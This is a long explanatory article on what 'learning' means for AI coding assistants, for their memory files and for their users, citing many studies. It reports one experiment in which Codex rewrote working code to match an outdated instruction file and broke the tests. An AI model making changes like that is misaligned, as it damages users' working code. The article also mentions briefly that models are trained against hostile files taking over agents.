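# Do AI coding assistants train their users or the models, and what does "learning" mean in each case?

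## What "learning" means for a model and for a programmer

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes, changes or explains source code at a programmer's request. Some assistants complete the line that the programmer is typing. Others, called coding agents, carry out a whole task in many steps by reading files, editing code and running commands. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are well-known coding assistants. Each is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The vendor adds standing instructions, file search, saved notes and an editor or terminal to work in.

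Programmers use the word "learn" for both assistants and themselves. They say that an assistant has learned their team's style, or worry that it is learning from their private code. They also say that they learn a lot from using it, or that they are forgetting how to program. These statements are about different processes. A model learns when training changes the numbers inside it, but an assistant can also seem to learn when it is only processing the same text again. A person learns through practice that has a lasting effect on what they know or can do.

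### Training, inference and the context window

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any given input. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a weight as a value that the model multiplies by another value. With inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the products add up to −2.0, and that sum is used in the next step of the calculation. A large model does billions of these multiplications for each piece of text it produces.

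Training is the process that sets the weights. The model receives an example and makes a prediction, and a formula turns the error into a single number, the loss, which is high when the prediction is bad. In the first stage of a language model's training, the prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is low if the token that really came next had a high probability. The training program then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it applies a rule:

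new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient points towards higher loss, so subtracting it moves the weights towards lower loss. The step size, which Google's glossary calls the learning rate, sets how far they move. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 6, the model predicts 3, and the loss, measured as the square of the error, is 9. The gradient is −18, which means that a higher weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 1 − 0.01 × (−18) = 1.18. The prediction rises to 3.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. Training a real model repeats this step over enormous amounts of text, for billions of weights at once. Vendors then train the model further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. This changes the same weights, as the psychologist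 Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. It doesn't compute a loss or gradient or apply the update rule, so the weights don't change. This is why Lin counts "LLMs learn from my chats" among the six misconceptions, together with the opposite belief that they remember nothing.

The context window does vary between requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. For a coding assistant, that means the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far and any files the assistant has opened. The window of a current flagship Claude model holds up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The product resends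 the whole window to the model at every turn; otherwise the tenth answer would have no connection to the first nine. When text in the window changes a model's behaviour, researchers call this in-context learning. The change lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

Products also keep information outside the model, in logs, user profiles and documents, and insert some of it into the context window when it seems relevant. Lin therefore suggests asking where the product stores information, how the product reuses it and under what policy, rather than whether the model "remembers me".

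### Learning and performance in people

Psychologists define learning in people more strictly than everyday usage does. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define it as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Retention, as Pan and Bjork (2020) explain it, is keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, while transfer is applying them in situations unlike those the person trained in. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards.

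Performance during practice can differ from lasting learning, and sometimes one improves as the other gets worse. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. Those who practiced one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who got the shapes in mixed order did better a week later. The British postal service commissioned a similar study on how to teach its workers to type new postcodes. Long daily sessions brought them up to speed in fewer days, but shorter sessions spread over more days produced skill that lasted better. Learning can also happen without visible progress. Rats that wandered through a maze for ten days without any reward seemed not to improve, but once food appeared at the end, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had received food from the start.

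It is hard for learners to notice any of this. Bjork (1999) warned that people can be fooled by their own performance during training, and the later review found that they often prefer the conditions that teach them less.

None of these experiments involved a coding assistant, so they are not evidence that assistants hinder learning. They do show that good output during practice is not enough to tell whether someone is learning. Output is even less informative when people use an assistant, because the assistant does part of the work. A function that passes its tests may be one the programmer could not have written alone.

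A programmer who uses an assistant might get better at two things. Programming skill is what a person can understand, write and debug without the assistant. Tool skill is the ability to get good results from the assistant, which includes knowing which tasks to hand over, what to put in a request and when to distrust an answer. Both count as human learning if they last, and someone can gain one while losing the other. Tool skill may also go out of date sooner. In July 2026 the blogger Simon Willison noted that putting examples into a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) was no longer best practice for the newest Claude models, and that long lists of prohibitions could make their results worse, so developers who had learned these habits had to drop them.

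### One correction on Monday

PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has a function called torch.norm that measures the size of a vector. The function is deprecated, meaning that the library's maintainers advise against using it and may eventually remove it. They recommend torch.linalg.norm instead. Suppose that on Monday an assistant keeps writing torch.norm, and the developer tells it to use the replacement.

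The habit comes from the training data. Public code is full of functions that have since been deprecated, and *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that every model it tested had trouble with them. The habit is also a matter of probability, so deleting a single entry in the weights would not remove it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions of the same piece of code, of which one used torch.norm, one used the replacement and three used other functions.

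For the rest of Monday's session, the correction is in the context window, where it makes the new function more likely in each later answer without changing the weights. This works only if the instruction has more influence than the old pattern, which isn't guaranteed. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models short descriptions of 270 real library changes and asked for code that used them. On average, about 75% of the answers took up the change at least partly, and only about 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. An assistant would probably follow Monday's instruction better now than these results suggest, because the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Many of the tasks also involved functions that were absent from the models' training data, which is harder than switching to a replacement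 the model already produces some of the time. Of the failures to take up a change, only 16% were reversions to the old usage, while 42% simply left the new function out.

The correction must also stay in the context window. When a long session nears the window's limit, the product may replace the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an instruction given only in conversation can disappear at that point, so the assistant might go back to using torch.norm on Monday afternoon.

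On Tuesday the developer opens a new session, which in Claude Code starts with a fresh context window. Monday's correction is gone unless the developer, a colleague or the assistant saved it in a memory file that the product loads at the start. The correction can also carry over through the code. If Monday's work replaced torch.norm throughout the project, the files the assistant opens on Tuesday contain the new function, and a model tends to continue in the style of the code it is given. The developer may well conclude that the assistant remembered the correction, although it only read the project's files.

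The earliest the model itself could change is its next release. Monday's message can contribute only if the vendor kept the record of the session, has permission to train on it, selects it, and turns it into a training signal strong enough to change the weights. The new model may equally well prefer torch.linalg.norm for reasons unrelated to this developer, such as a larger share of recent code in its training data. Or it may still write torch.norm, because old code that uses it is still on the internet. Some vendors may retrain often enough to deploy a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) by Tuesday, but the same conditions would apply.

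It is hard to change one habit in a model's weights. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary further training changes the weights globally, so it is an inefficient way to correct a single function. Liu and colleagues tested eight methods for making small models unlearn deprecated functions. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the usual training update so that the model gets worse at producing the old code. It suppressed the old functions but also disrupted much of the behaviour worth keeping. The best compromise combined it with ordinary training on code that the model should still be able to write. For one of the three models, the researchers used 3,043 examples to unlearn 81 functions, or about 38 per function, whereas Monday's developer supplied only one example.

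The developer evidently knew on Monday that torch.norm was outdated, or had at least just read a warning about it. Whether the developer gained any programming skill depends on what happened next. A developer who looked up how the replacement differs and rewrote a call by hand may still know it in a month, but one who pasted the warning into the chat and approved the result may not, even though the code would look the same on Monday evening. The developer may also have learned that this assistant is unreliable about library versions and that it helps to state the version at the start. That is tool skill, which also counts as learning only if the developer still applies it some weeks later.

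### When an assistant seems to get better

Suppose that by summer the same developer finds that the assistant rarely suggests an outdated function. The vendor may have released a model with new weights. It may instead have kept the model and changed the product around it, with different standing instructions or better file search. It may also have added a filter. Liu and colleagues describe a method that detects deprecated functions in the output, inserts the replacement and has the model continue from there, without changing the weights. The saved notes may have grown, so that every session now starts with more of the project's rules. The developer may also have become better at writing requests. The developer would see the same improvement in each case, and since the same request can produce different code each time, a run of good answers may also be luck.

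The same difficulty arises in the best-documented case, in which an assistant seemed to get worse. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful. A new instruction to keep answers short also hurt the quality of the code, and one of the company's evaluations later showed a 3% drop. This is the vendor's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the weights to confirm it, but Anthropic does admit its own mistakes. It says its staff had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Even with records that no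 user has, they took more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

The causes of a change in a model's behavior can be hard to separate. In that episode, the instruction to be brief went out on April 16, the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched to the new model that day and noticed a difference was dealing with both new weights and a changed product. Infrastructure faults can add to the confusion. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in answer quality in August and early September 2025 to infrastructure bugs.

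Isolating one cause requires holding the others constant. This is fairly easy for in-context learning, because researchers can run the same model on the same tasks several times, with and without a piece of text in its context window, and compare the results. Comparing checkpoints on identical tasks shows the effect of training, but for commercial assistants usually only the vendor can trace a difference to user feedback, so the public evidence is largely what vendors report. Their data-use terms show which records they may train on, but not which ones they did train on.

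When testing what people have learned, timing matters most. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* distinguishes a test right after practice, which may pick up only a temporary effect, from a retention test given hours or days later and a transfer test on a changed task. A test of programming skill must also be taken with the assistant switched off, and randomly assigning some programmers an assistant and others none guards against existing differences between the groups. A test of skill with the tool needs the assistant switched on, with the same model and product for everyone. Long-run records of use can show habits forming over months, which short experiments miss. But the model, the product, the saved notes and the user may all have changed in that time, so a rising share of accepted suggestions can't by itself show which of them improved.

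## What an assistant picks up from its context window and saved notes

Suppose the developer who corrected torch.norm on Monday also added a line to the project's memory file: "Use torch.linalg.norm instead of torch.norm." On Tuesday the developer opens a new session and asks for a function that scales vectors to length one. The model's weights haven't changed since Monday, so it can pick up information about this project only from text it receives.

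### How the product builds a request

An ordinary program puts that text together. Claude Code starts with a system prompt that Anthropic wrote, then inserts a message that counts as the user's, although the developer never typed it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces this message, which contains an order to follow the instructions below "exactly as written", then the developer's personal instruction file, then the project's file with the line about torch.norm. The product also loads an index of the notes it has saved about the project. The developer's request comes after all of this.

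At this point the model has seen none of the project's code. Its first output is usually a tool call, such as a search for places where the project already scales vectors. The product runs the search, appends the results and sends the whole text to the model again. If the model requests a file, the product appends that too, and the exchange continues until the model writes its edit and a final reply. Assistants built into an editor can also attach the file the developer has open.

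Most of what the model processes is text it has already processed. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran OpenAI's agent Codex on small code changes. Without a memory file, it used an average of about 353,000 input tokens per change. About 93% of them came from a cache, meaning the provider had processed the same text shortly before and reused the intermediate results.

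Within the model's calculation, only those intermediate results reflect Tuesday's project. The model computes them from its weights and the text, and uses them to pick the next token. A provider may keep them for a while to avoid recomputing them, but they don't change the weights, and someone else who asks the same model about torch.norm an hour later doesn't benefit from them.

### Learning or recall?

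*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, made this way of steering a model famous. Brown and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and then a new word. GPT-3 continued the pattern without any update to its weights, and the larger models in the series gained more from the examples than the smaller ones. The paper left open whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognized one from its training, and researchers still disagree about this.

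Some think the model runs something like a learning algorithm while it processes text. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on pairs of inputs and outputs from random linear functions. Given examples from a new function, the networks predicted its outputs about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting linear functions.

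A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the prompt pairs input 1 with output 2, and input 2 with output 4, and asks for the output at 3. Ordinary training could fit a single weight to these examples. If the weight starts at 0, the gradient of the squared error is −2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −20. With a step size of 0.1 the new weight is 2, which predicts 6. But the same prediction comes out if no weight ever changes:

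prediction = 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

Each example's output (2 and 4) counts in proportion to the product of its input and the new input. A transformer's attention layers calculate much the same kind of sum, counting earlier items in the text according to how well they match the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) worked out weights that make a simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. They also found that networks trained on such problems behaved very similarly to this layer.

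Others think the examples in a prompt mainly help the model find something it learned in training. Xie and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning as inferring what kind of document the prompt comes from. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the labels. Wei and colleagues (2023) then swapped the labels systematically, so that "positive" meant negative. Large models often followed the swap, while small ones kept to the usual meaning. How much a model learns from the examples evidently depends on the model and the task. The linear-function networks were trained only on linear-function problems, so they show what a transformer can do but not whether a commercial coding model does the same.

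Recall would be enough for the line about torch.norm, because the model already saw the replacement in training. The model has to rely more on the context to use a function released last week, and this is where the models that Ashik and colleagues tested did so poorly.

### Long contexts and shortened ones

A bigger window doesn't guarantee that the model uses everything in it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) cites earlier work in which models often underused material in the middle of a long prompt. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer ones less reliably.

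In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an agent's history of a project grows. They ran Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on real bug fixes and similar tasks from Python projects, and checked its work with automated tests. Before each task, the agent worked through earlier tasks from the same project, in order. They blocked most of the web because the agent otherwise found the published fixes and solved 93% of the tasks that way.

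In one condition the agent received the complete records of its earlier work. On 50 tasks that it could usually solve without them, its success rate was 94.0% with no history, 92.7% with a history that mixed related and unrelated tasks, and 90.0% with a longer history of up to 35 tasks. On 133 tasks that it usually failed, the corresponding rates rose from 35.3% to 37.3% and then 39.6%. Chance could account for much of these small differences, but they fit the idea that a long history slightly distracts an agent when it needs no help.

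The researchers also tried five memory systems, programs that condense the history or select from it. Agents with the full records needed roughly a third fewer steps than agents with condensed notes, and they searched and opened fewer files. Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes left out the order in which the agent inspected the code, its failed attempts and its test results, so it had to rediscover them. But with the longest histories, each hard task took about 33 million input tokens, against about 6 million with condensed notes. The best memory system also solved more of the hard tasks, 42.6%. The omissions seem to have added to the agent's work more than they reduced its correct answers.

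This is only indirect evidence about the summary a product makes when a session nears the limit of its context window, because Chen and colleagues switched that feature off. In Claude Code, at least, the line about torch.norm would remain in context after such a summary, because the product rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the conversation. Instruction files in subfolders return only when the model next works in those subfolders.

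### Who writes the notes

Project rule files are now common. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found that 26.3% had a CLAUDE.md or an AGENTS.md, the format that several competing agents share. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. About three quarters of the sets had rules on code conventions. Most individual instructions came without a reason.

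Claude Code and Codex both have a command that drafts one of these files from the existing code, so developers don't always write them themselves. At least 16% of the sets in Zarzycki's census showed signs of such a command. Assistants also write notes as they work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that some, such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, keep knowledge between sessions, while others treat every task as independent.

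| Notes | Who writes them | When they load | How to inspect or delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in Claude Code | Developers, sometimes from the assistant's draft | At the start of a session; in subfolders, when the model works there | Edit the file; the /memory command lists the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files |
| Auto memory in Claude Code | The assistant | Up to 200 lines or 25 KB of an index at the start; other notes on demand | Open the folder through /memory and edit or delete the files |
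| Copilot Memory | The assistant | When an entry seems relevant to the task | Personal settings for preferences; repository settings for shared facts |
| Cursor rules | Developers, or the assistant on request | Always, for matching files, when relevant, or when the developer names the rule | Edit the file or use the Customize panel |

Claude Code's auto memory is on by default in local sessions. It saves notes on the developer's preferences and corrections, current work, and where to find outside information. The assistant is supposed to skip anything it can work out from the code. These notes stay on one machine, so a colleague won't receive a correction unless someone adds it to the shared project file.

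According to GitHub, Copilot Memory makes facts stored during one developer's session available to everyone who uses the feature on the same repository, while personal preferences are tied to the individual user. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual paying users in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

If a user asks the agent to forget one of these entries, the agent only downvotes it, and permanent deletion happens in GitHub's settings, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Repository administrators can switch the feature off, but existing facts remain in storage (GitHub, 2026).

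Cursor users gave conflicting accounts of what happened to its automatic memories. In late 2025, a user who had saved a note after every mistake found the list gone. Someone replied in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025) that Cursor had removed the feature on purpose, and described how to export the notes as rules. In another thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, someone replied that only the screen for managing memories was gone. In a third, *Can't clear memories*, a user complained that the agent still reported access to 32 memories and that there was no way to delete them. An agent's description of its own memory is weak evidence, but the user had no better way to check.

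According to Cursor's *Rules*, the written rules that remain don't affect Tab, the feature that completes code as the developer types. A developer could therefore see the agent follow the line about torch.norm while Tab suggests completions that don't.

### When the notes go out of date

A note that was correct when written can be wrong a month later. Zarzycki found that developers of popular open-source projects had edited about four in five sets of instructions after creating them, whereas Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of such files had never changed. The difference may be that popular open-source projects get more upkeep, but their instructions can become outdated too. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository included an instruction for agents to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

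Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do in this situation. In each project, the instruction file prescribed one convention, such as logging for messages, and all the existing code used another, such as print. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for logging could not explain the results. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to every project. Their new code followed the outdated file in 90.1% of choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

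Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu argue that the model follows the memory file over the code because the file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output. Vendors train models to prioritize instructions so that a hostile web page or file can't take control of the agent. To test this explanation, they added a sentence to the developer's personal instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. The result fits their explanation, but almost any explicit instruction might have changed the outcome. Delivering the memory file as tool output would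 have been a more direct test.

The sentence could also backfire on the developer with the torch.norm problem. If most of the project still uses the old function, the memory file is right and the code is outdated. An assistant given that sentence would have reason to keep using torch.norm. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file, not the code, was outdated.

Copilot Memory stores each fact about a repository with references to the supporting code, and checks those references against the current branch before using the fact. It also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Personal preferences have no code to check against, so for those GitHub relies on the model's judgement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes another gap. Developers can return a codebase to an earlier version, but the agent's memory doesn't use that mechanism, so it may still contain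 notes about changes the developer has undone.

### Do the notes improve the work?

An assistant can follow its notes closely without solving more tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less popular ones whose developers had written memory files. Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

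Generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an average task from the less popular projects cost $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a generated one and $1.30 with one written by the developers. The agents searched more, read more and ran more tests. Many files gave an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

The same experiment gives good evidence that the files change behaviour. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Such a change needn't affect the success rate. A function that calls torch.norm may pass the same tests as one that calls its replacement, so a benchmark that counts passed tests wouldn't show that the developer's memory file had worked.

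Gloaguen and colleagues found extra costs, but in Lulla and colleagues' study of 124 small changes, an AGENTS.md file cut Codex's median running time from about 99 seconds to 70 and its median output by 17%. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the resulting code was correct. Khatri suggests that such studies disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. That can't fully explain the difference here, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and its costs went up. It may have mattered more that Lulla and colleagues selected files with particular kinds of content and limited the changes to 100 lines.

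Khatri's experiment had 17 tasks and found no measurable effect on success. With so few tasks, it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. Its most useful result is small and comes from one project, whose file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning and 2.4 times with it. This comparison covers only four tasks, and the number of full runs fell on three of them, but the benefit is plausible because the agent could otherwise learn how long the tests took only by waiting for them to run.

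Notes drawn from an agent's own past work have mixed results too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, most memory systems helped somewhat on tasks that the agent usually failed. On tasks it usually solved, memory was slightly more likely to cause a failure than to prevent one when the history included unrelated work. The researchers read the failed attempts and found 115 in which a note had visibly misled the agent, most often into applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program.

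*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory under more favorable conditions, using 111 tasks for which a lesson from the project's history had already helped a reference model. Five other models received the same lessons, and their success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 points, but every margin of error included zero. When four memory systems had to find useful lessons themselves, the agent did no better than without memory in 11 of 12 combinations of system and model. The history evidently contained some useful information, but the systems rarely delivered it in a usable form. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may use notes better or need them less.

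### Does a saved note count as learning?

Vendors describe their assistants both as starting without memory and as learning. Anthropic's documentation says that every session starts with a fresh context window, but also that auto memory lets Claude "learn from your corrections". Cursor's page on rules says that language models keep no memory between completions, while Cursor's *Automations* describes a memory tool with which agents "learn from past runs". GitHub (2026) introduced Copilot's memory as a system that lets agents "learn and improve".

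One can argue that the product as a whole has learned. Before Monday the assistant wrote torch.norm, and now it usually doesn't. The change lasts from one session to the next and extends to functions requested after the developer wrote the line. This is close to how psychologists define learning, as a lasting change in behaviour that carries over to new situations. A developer who no longer has to repeat the correction has little reason to care whether it is stored in the weights or in a file.

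The argument against calling this learning is that the model itself has not changed. If the line is removed, the model goes back to its old habit at the old rate. If the same file is loaded into a competitor's product, a model that never received the correction will follow the line too. On this view, the developer has learned something and written it down, and the model reads it afresh each time.

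Saved notes are better distinguished from training by how far their effects reach than by whether they can be undone. A vendor can also undo training by going back to an older checkpoint, and nobody would conclude that the training had taught the model nothing. A note works only while it is in the context window, where it takes up room and may conflict with other text. Notes are also better at supplying facts than ability. Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had mostly known enough about the project. In one, the agent had built a complete optimization step for a compiler but made a logic mistake that no line in a memory file would have prevented.

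So the assistant can be said to learn if "learning" covers its notes as well as the model, but the model's weights don't change. The distinction matters in practice to the user because notes in a file can remain after the feature that created them is gone. The Cursor user who lost a list of memories had called it a competitive advantage. After exporting it, the user said the memories were almost no different from ordinary rule files and carried on with the new version.

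## How accepted and rejected suggestions are used to train a model

Unlike saved notes, a developer's response to a code suggestion can end up changing a model's weights. Suppose the developer from the earlier example is typing in an editor with code completion, and torch.norm appears in grey text after the cursor. The developer can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to dismiss it or keep typing, and the product can log the outcome as an accept/reject signal. Vendors can collect millions of these signals a day without interrupting developers to ask for feedback.

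Developers accept a suggestion with a definite keystroke, but a product usually has to infer rejection. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied GitHub Copilot logs in which continuing to type counted as a rejection. The software in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open-source attempt to reproduce Cursor's training method, also records a rejection if ten seconds pass without the developer pressing Tab. It would record the same rejection whether the developer ignored a suggestion because it used torch.norm, an outdated function, or missed it while looking at another window.

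Vendors can use records of accepted and rejected suggestions to measure how well a product is doing, to train a small separate program that selects which suggestions appear, or to update the weights of the language model that writes the suggestions. Only the last use trains the language model itself.

### Measuring a product

The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) reports a rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot. A vendor can compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which gives each version to a different random group of users.

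JetBrains, a maker of code editors, also tracks the ratio of completed code, which is the share of code in the editor that came from completion. *Mellum* (2025), a report on the company's completion model, uses both this ratio and the acceptance rate. The two can differ a lot. A tool that made one very safe suggestion a day could have a high acceptance rate and a ratio close to zero.

Accepts and rejects can affect which model users receive even if they aren't used in training. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that predicts the developer's next change, and tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests. Developers' accepts and rejects in these tests don't train the candidates, but they help decide which one is released to everyone else. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 without finding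 one good enough to replace the model from May, and released a new one in November.

### Filtering suggestions

Early versions of Copilot used a filter to predict whether a suggestion was worth requesting. In *Copilot Internals*, Thakkar took apart the editor extension and found that the filter was a logistic regression, a simple formula that combines weighted inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Code that ended in a closing parenthesis got a lower score than code that ended in an opening one, which makes sense because a closed expression is more likely to be finished. If the score was below 0.15, the extension didn't send the request to the language model, so no suggestion appeared. In *Smarter, more efficient coding*, GitHub later credited better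 filtering with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate.

A filter that hides suggestions programmers are likely to reject can raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions themselves. Mozannar and colleagues trained one on logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft and tested it on logs not used in training. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions in the test logs, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. For every 100 suggestions, the filter would hide about 24 that the programmers rejected and one that they accepted, raising the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 28%.

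Live tests show a similar trade-off. In A/B tests at JetBrains, reported in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), filtering raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. The company also applied fixed rules alongside the trained filter, such as hiding code that doesn't compile, which may explain part of the rise in acceptance. Chance could explain the falls in the ratio of completed code, because each group had only 62 to 151 users, but the ratio fell in all three languages.

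De Moor and colleagues also tested a model that blocks requests before the language model runs. It blocked about 20% of them, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. After a blocked request, the developer keeps typing, which can trigger another request. Accept/reject logs have this problem in general, because each suggestion affects what the developer does next and therefore which suggestions can follow.

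The filter learns from users in the narrow sense that its weights come from their behaviour. The language model behind it does not learn from them, so the model would write torch.norm as often as before, although the developer would see it less often.

### A reward for each suggestion

Cursor used accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model that writes them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published on September 12, 2025. Cursor Tab predicts the user's next edit whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter like Copilot's, which they guess predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion. They preferred to train the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, because it already had a detailed representation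 of the code.

They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward and less likely when they earn a low one. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

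This is above zero only if p is more than 0.25, so the model gets more reward by showing only suggestions above that level. Suppose p is 0.4. Out of 100 such suggestions, users accept 40 and reject 60, for a total reward of 30 − 15 = 15, or 0.15 per suggestion. If p is 0.1, the 10 acceptances add 7.5 and the 90 rejections subtract 22.5, for an average of −0.15, so showing nothing is better.

The vendor sets the threshold by choosing the rewards. Rewards of 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one would give an expected reward of p − 0.15 and move the threshold to 15%, the same number as Copilot's old cut-off.

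The model never receives p. Each log entry contains only one acceptance or rejection, and a method called policy gradient turns many of these entries into changes to the weights. The "policy" is the Tab model, treated as a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The method uses this equation:

gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the output)

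For each output the model has tried, the gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The logarithm compensates for common outputs appearing more often in the average. The training program adds the gradient to the weights because a higher reward is better, whereas it would subtract the gradient of a loss.

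A toy model with one possible suggestion and a single weight, w, shows the suggestion with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). If w is 0, the suggestion appears half the time, and the gradient of the log probability of showing it is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one acceptance, with a reward of 0.75, moves w to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the probability of showing the suggestion rises to 59%. One rejection, with a reward of −0.25, instead moves w to −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, and the probability falls to 47%. If the model shows nothing, the reward is 0 and w stays the same. An acceptance moves the weight three times as far as a rejection, so the two balance when users reject three suggestions for each one they accept, which matches the 25% threshold.

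In the real model, the same update also affects which code the model writes. Rejecting torch.norm makes that completion less likely in similar places, but it doesn't show what the developer wanted instead. The model can learn this only if it sometimes suggests torch.linalg.norm and users accept it, so the method needs some randomness in the model's output. A typed correction provides far more information because it includes the replacement.

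Another weakness of the simplified reward is that it ignores how much work a suggestion saves. A single word that users accept 90% of the time would receive an average reward of 0.65, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time would receive only 0.15, although the function may save much more work. Jackson and colleagues say their actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code, but they do not publish the formula.

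### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient equation holds only for outputs that come from the current weights. Suppose an update makes torch.norm rarer and torch.linalg.norm more common. The old logs would contain many reactions to torch.norm but few to torch.linalg.norm, so they would poorly predict how users will react to the new model. Cursor therefore gives the new checkpoint to users, records their reactions and uses them for the next update. Jackson and colleagues say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data. They say most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and release a new model every few months.

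At an average of 400 million requests a day, between 25 and 33 million arrive during one cycle. Cursor doesn't say how many of them lead to a visible suggestion or enter the training data. If the developer rejects torch.norm on Monday morning, that rejection could influence the weights by the afternoon, but it would be one of many signals. The developer would notice a change only if many other people had rejected the function too. By contrast, a line in a memory file takes effect immediately, but only in one project.

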